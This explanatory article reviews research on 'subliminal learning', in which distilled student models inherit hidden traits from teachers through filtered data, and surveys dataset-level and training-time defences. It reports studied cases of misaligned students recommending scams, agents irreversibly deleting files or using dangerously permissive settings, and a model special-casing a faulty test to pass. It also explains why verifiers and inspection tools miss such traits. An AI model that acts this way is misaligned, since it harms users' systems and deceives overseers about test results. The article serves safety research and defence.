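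Suppose a teacher model writes lists of ten random digits, and 11 percent of its digits are sevens instead of 10 percent. No single list is wrong, so a verifier that checks for correctness rejects none of them, and the pattern remains in the filtered data. Across 10,000 lists, the teacher writes about 11,000 sevens instead of 10,000, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 200 or 300.

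An excess of sevens would be harmless in itself. But such patterns can carry traits that have nothing to do with numbers.

### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter kept only completions in a strict numerical format. The team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers and asked it about its favourite animal. The copy now favoured owls, although its training data contained no words. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, a news summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, puts the share of owl answers at over 60 percent, against about 12 percent for comparison. As a control, the team trained another copy on numbers that the model had written without the owl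 instruction.

The same thing happened with other animals, with trees, and with misalignment, meaning a tendency to give harmful or hostile answers. In the experiment most like ordinary distillation, a misaligned teacher wrote reasoning traces for math problems. The filter kept only traces with correct answers and no visible sign of misalignment. A student trained on these traces still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

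Cloud and colleagues searched for clues that the filter might have missed. Language models prompted to detect the trait could not do so reliably, and the researchers found nothing when they read many examples themselves. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and they concluded that nobody could meaningfully separate the two. That is true of single sequences, but not necessarily of a whole dataset. Counting sevens in the example above would also score about 0.53 on a single list, but it would be conclusive over 10,000 lists.

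In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) generated solutions to school mathematics problems with teacher models that preferred a particular animal, then removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal. Training on the remaining data raised the probability that a student model would name that animal by 3.3 percentage points on average across five models. Most of this average came from Gemma-3-4B, which rose by 13.3 points, while the other four rose by about a point or less.

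### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever their topic, moves the student towards the teacher.

A toy model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its owl score, 3a + b, determines how much it favours owls. Its number score, a + 2b, determines which numbers it writes. A developer creates a teacher by moving the parameters in the direction that raises the owl score fastest, to a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. This raises the owl score to 1. It also raises the number score to 0.5, because both scores depend on the same parameters.

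Now a fresh copy trains to match the teacher's number score. Gradient descent moves it in the direction that raises the number score fastest, and the score reaches 0.5 at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. The copy's owl score is then 0.5, half the teacher's, although no training example involved an owl.

This is not a lucky choice of numbers. Write g_owl and g_num for the directions that raise each score fastest. The teacher's change shifts its number score in proportion to g_owl · g_num, and copying that shift changes the student's owl score in proportion to

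(g_owl · g_num)²

which is never negative. If loving owls had lowered the number score instead, imitating the lower score would still have raised the owl score.

The argument fails when the student's parameters affect its outputs differently from the teacher's. If another student's number score were a − 3b, it would match the teacher at a = 0.05 and b = −0.15, and its owl score would stay at 0. This fits Cloud and colleagues' observation that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

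However, the theorem covers less than the experiments do. Real training takes thousands of steps on sampled text. And a teacher that was only instructed to love owls has the same parameters as the student, so training can't move the student's parameters any closer to the teacher's.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. The team found that the owl-style instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that a student trained on the numbers generated under that instruction learns a similar vector. When they removed the student's learned shift along that vector, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared.

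The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of the 16 animals the team tried on Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector directly never made the model prefer the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences from the data either. A trait that a single vector can't produce may be hard to pass on this way.

The traits a student inherits can be crude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students' internal representations shifted towards an animal in the same way whether their teacher loved it, hated it or just thought about it a lot. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teaching one trait also shifted related traits, in consistent clusters.

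### More accepted examples make the trait clearer

The lists of digits suggest that a larger dataset exposes a faint pattern better, and Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that it does in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They gave teachers a preference for one of 16 animals and trained students on different amounts of the numbers those teachers generated. With 1,000 examples, the intended animal gained more than every alternative in only 2 of the 16 cases. Students of a tiger-loving teacher, for instance, might lean towards lions. With 40,000 examples, the intended animal gained the most in 14 cases.

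More examples usually mean more training, which could have explained the result, so the team fixed the total at 60,000 training rows and varied only how many were unique. Students trained on more unique examples still showed the trait more clearly.

They also told a teacher to be evil, had it write numbers, and put 300 open-ended questions to its students.

| Number sequences used for training | Unsafe answers, judged by language models | Unsafe answers, judged by people |
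|---|---|---|
| Control (ordinary teacher) | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 | 33.7% | 38.0% |

A common safety test would have missed this change. The students' replies to openly harmful requests began with a refusal about as often as before. The change appeared in the students' advice and opinions. For example, they recommended online scams for making quick money.

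These results show a risk of larger datasets that the earlier calculations left out. A stricter filter weakens a hidden trait only by shrinking the dataset, because what it checks is unrelated to the trait. A developer who then generates more outputs to restore the original size should expect the trait to return. Small pilot runs are also an unreliable test for the trait, because a student trained on 1,000 examples may look harmless when one trained on 40,000 would not.

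Students can inherit useful abilities the same way. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on school mathematics and trained students only on its number sequences, the students got better at mathematics. Shuffling the sequences so that they no longer matched their prompts removed most of the gain.

A small dataset does not guarantee safety, though. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts where milder actions would do. The teacher then wrote plans for 400 safe tasks, such as listing directories, and a filter discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "wipe". In three repetitions, 64, 245 and 127 plans survived. Students trained on these plans chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time when given ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2 percent for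 the untrained model.

Some of that gap does not come from the teacher's habit, because students distilled from a teacher with only reversible actions also became somewhat more destructive in this test. When agents could look into a problem before acting, that general effect vanished but the inherited one remained. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of those longer episodes, against 6.4 percent for the untrained model. Results varied a lot between training runs, from 8.8 to 59.8 percent on the first test. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, the students used a dangerously permissive setting in 7.7 percent of cases, and the untrained model never did.

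The filter's yield could have served as a warning here. It kept 397 to 400 of the 400 plans from the control teachers, but between 16 and 61 percent of those from the biased one. A teacher that so often mentions deletion in tasks that don't call for it is flawed, and discarding those plans doesn't correct the flaw.

### Learning to game tests from honest answers

A student can learn from hidden statistical patterns that a verifier misses, and also from readable text that the verifier doesn't check. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. A program could pass every test only by cheating, with a special case for the faulty one. A system prompt encouraged this, and the model did it 28 percent of the time.

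The team then built a training set of 146 honest solutions by drawing ten answers per problem, having a language model check them for cheating, and removing two or three more cheats by hand. After being fine-tuned on these solutions without the encouraging prompt, the model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Cheating fell when the team kept the prompt in place during training.

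The reasoning traces suggest why. Half of them mentioned the tests and 32 percent contained a stated intention to pass them, even though the final programs were honest. The student presumably learned to think about the tests without being asked to, and that sometimes led it to cheat. A check on the final program can't detect this kind of reasoning, just as a check on the final answer can't detect invalid reasoning behind a correct one.

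Hidden model-specific patterns may have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation. The team trained three other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. But every model cheated more when trained without the prompt than when trained with it. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would be the decisive follow-up, but the post doesn't report one. The dataset is very small, and the team saw the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it.

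Developers can also benefit from a mismatch between the generation prompt and the training prompt. In a later method called recontextualization, Azarbal and colleagues generate outputs with a prompt that discourages bad behaviour, then train on those outputs with a more tolerant prompt.

Both routes are possible even when the filter makes no mistakes. A more familiar danger is that the filter mistakenly passes examples of cheating. Wang (2026) reports that a small fraction of such examples in the training data is enough to teach a model to cheat.

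### Which models are affected?

Other groups have confirmed subliminal learning, but it is less general than the first results suggested. van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Gemma-3-4B, but found almost no effect in Ministral-8B. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. In the most extreme case, Qwen named Donald Trump in 0.06 percent of answers after training on ordinary numbers and in 78 percent after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. Traits transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers. For dogs, elephants and tigers, training made Qwen less likely to name the teacher's favourite.

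The strongest challenge comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a setting called its rank. Before training, the model named wolves in 9 percent of its answers. Training it on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves raised this to 21 percent at rank 8, 50 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. When the team trained all of the model's parameters instead, subliminal learning disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

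The trait also depended on the system prompt. When the student was trained with Qwen's standard system prompt but tested without one, the result at rank 32 fell from 50 percent to 13.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact, which fairly describes the animal experiments on open models. This gives developers limited reassurance, because many use LoRA and they normally deploy a model with the prompt it trained on. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the strong effects that Cloud and colleagues saw in GPT-4.1 depended on LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found no effect in Llama 3.1, although Dang and colleagues had already seen the habit of deleting things spread in that model.

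A dataset can carry a teacher's trait even if a student trained on it doesn't acquire that trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's trait from datasets that had not affected the student. They then produced subliminal learning in models that had seemed immune by changing the training method, for example by updating only the part of the model that represents input tokens.

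Trait transfer depends less strictly on a shared base model than it first appeared to. This dependence is still the most reassuring finding for distillation, because many teachers and students come from different developers. Dong and colleagues assigned a Qwen teacher one of five identities (Qwen itself, Claude, GPT, Llama or Mistral), removed every mention of the name, and trained a Gemma student on the output. With 100,000 examples, the student ranked the assigned identity first in all five cases. Animal and plant preferences also passed between model families, though more weakly. Hu and colleagues cite another study in which traits passed between models when the prompts covered many subjects, as prompts in real distillation data usually do.

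### Checks on the whole dataset, and on the student

If the signal lies in the dataset as a whole, a check has to examine the whole dataset. Hu and colleagues search for the hidden instruction that best explains the data. No instruction should predict the teacher's outputs better than the one it actually had, by the same cross-entropy argument that justifies training on sampled text. Their method, SALVE, first optimises a string of numbers that takes the place of a system prompt. It then has the model put that string into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On number sequences from teachers instructed to love a particular animal, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 for the best older method.

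*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares how several datasets from the same teacher change a student's parameters. A hidden trait should change them in much the same way each time, while the skills involved differ from task to task. Suppose three datasets move the student by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 8 and 5 in the direction of some skill. The average movement is larger for the skill (5) than for the trait (1). Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, so the trait stands out. Researchers can then exaggerate that direction to see what it does, or remove it. In the paper's tests, removing it suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of performance. But the method always returns some direction, so a person still has to judge whether it is a trait or just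 a skill that every task needed.

Other methods change the training. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalise the student for drifting from its original behaviour, and reduce the penalty as training proceeds. In their mathematics experiment, this cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the gain in accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. With Llama-3-8B, however, it lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the prompts was less reliable. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) restricts drift only along the direction of the trait, which reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.6 to 6.5 percent, but the developer must know which trait to look for.

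Mixing data from several teachers may not stop a student from inheriting their traits. When Dong and colleagues combined two datasets that favoured different traits, the students tended to acquire both. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping only what the sources agree on. The method trains one model on each source, gives each candidate token the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it, and then rescales. If one model gives "panda" a probability of 40 percent and another gives it 5 percent, averaging would yield 22.5 percent, while taking the minimum yields 5 percent, or about 8 after rescaling. A new student then trains on responses generated by the combined models. In the paper's experiments, this suppressed hidden animal preferences and kept a habit that both sources taught. It would presumably not help if all the sources used the same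 teacher, since they would then agree on its traits as well.

The most direct check is to test the student, whatever its data looked like. The results above suggest testing it after training on the full dataset, with the system prompt it will have in deployment, and asking open-ended questions as well as openly harmful ones. A developer still has to think of the right questions, and tools that inspect a model's internals may not find what those questions miss. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted quirks in small models, such as a preference for Italian food, then distilled them into students from another model family. The students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers did, but the tools were generally much worse at finding them in the students.

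### What about ordinary teachers?

In all of these experiments on inherited traits, researchers planted the trait in the teacher, usually by telling it outright to love an animal or to be evil. Cloud and colleagues call the traits they used simplistic, according to a notice from Nature Asia. The experiments show that filtered data can carry a trait, but they don't measure how much an ordinary teacher, with no planted trait, passes on.

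A student may inherit less from an ordinary teacher, because an ordinary model's leanings are probably weaker than an instruction to think about owls all the time, and many may not correspond to a single steering vector. But it may also inherit more, because the theorem applies to any difference between teacher and student, including ones nobody has thought to test for, and real distillation datasets are often much larger than 40,000 examples.

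The risk also depends on whether the two models share a starting point. It should be low for pairs that don't, such as GPT-3 and GPT-2 XL, or DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen. It should be higher when a company fine-tunes one version of a model and uses its outputs to train another version of the same base. A model that trains on its own outputs has no separate teacher to move towards, unless the developer used a special prompt to generate those outputs and left it out during training. Developers routinely do this with prompts that contain hints, answers or notes on good procedure, and GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat from honest solutions after a prompt was removed in this way.

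To measure the risk for ordinary teachers, researchers could take two teachers fine-tuned by normal methods from the same base model, filter their outputs in the same way, and train one copy of that base model on each teacher's filtered outputs. If the students' behaviour on unrelated questions differed in the same ways as their teachers' did, the filter would have let through ordinary traits as well as planted ones.
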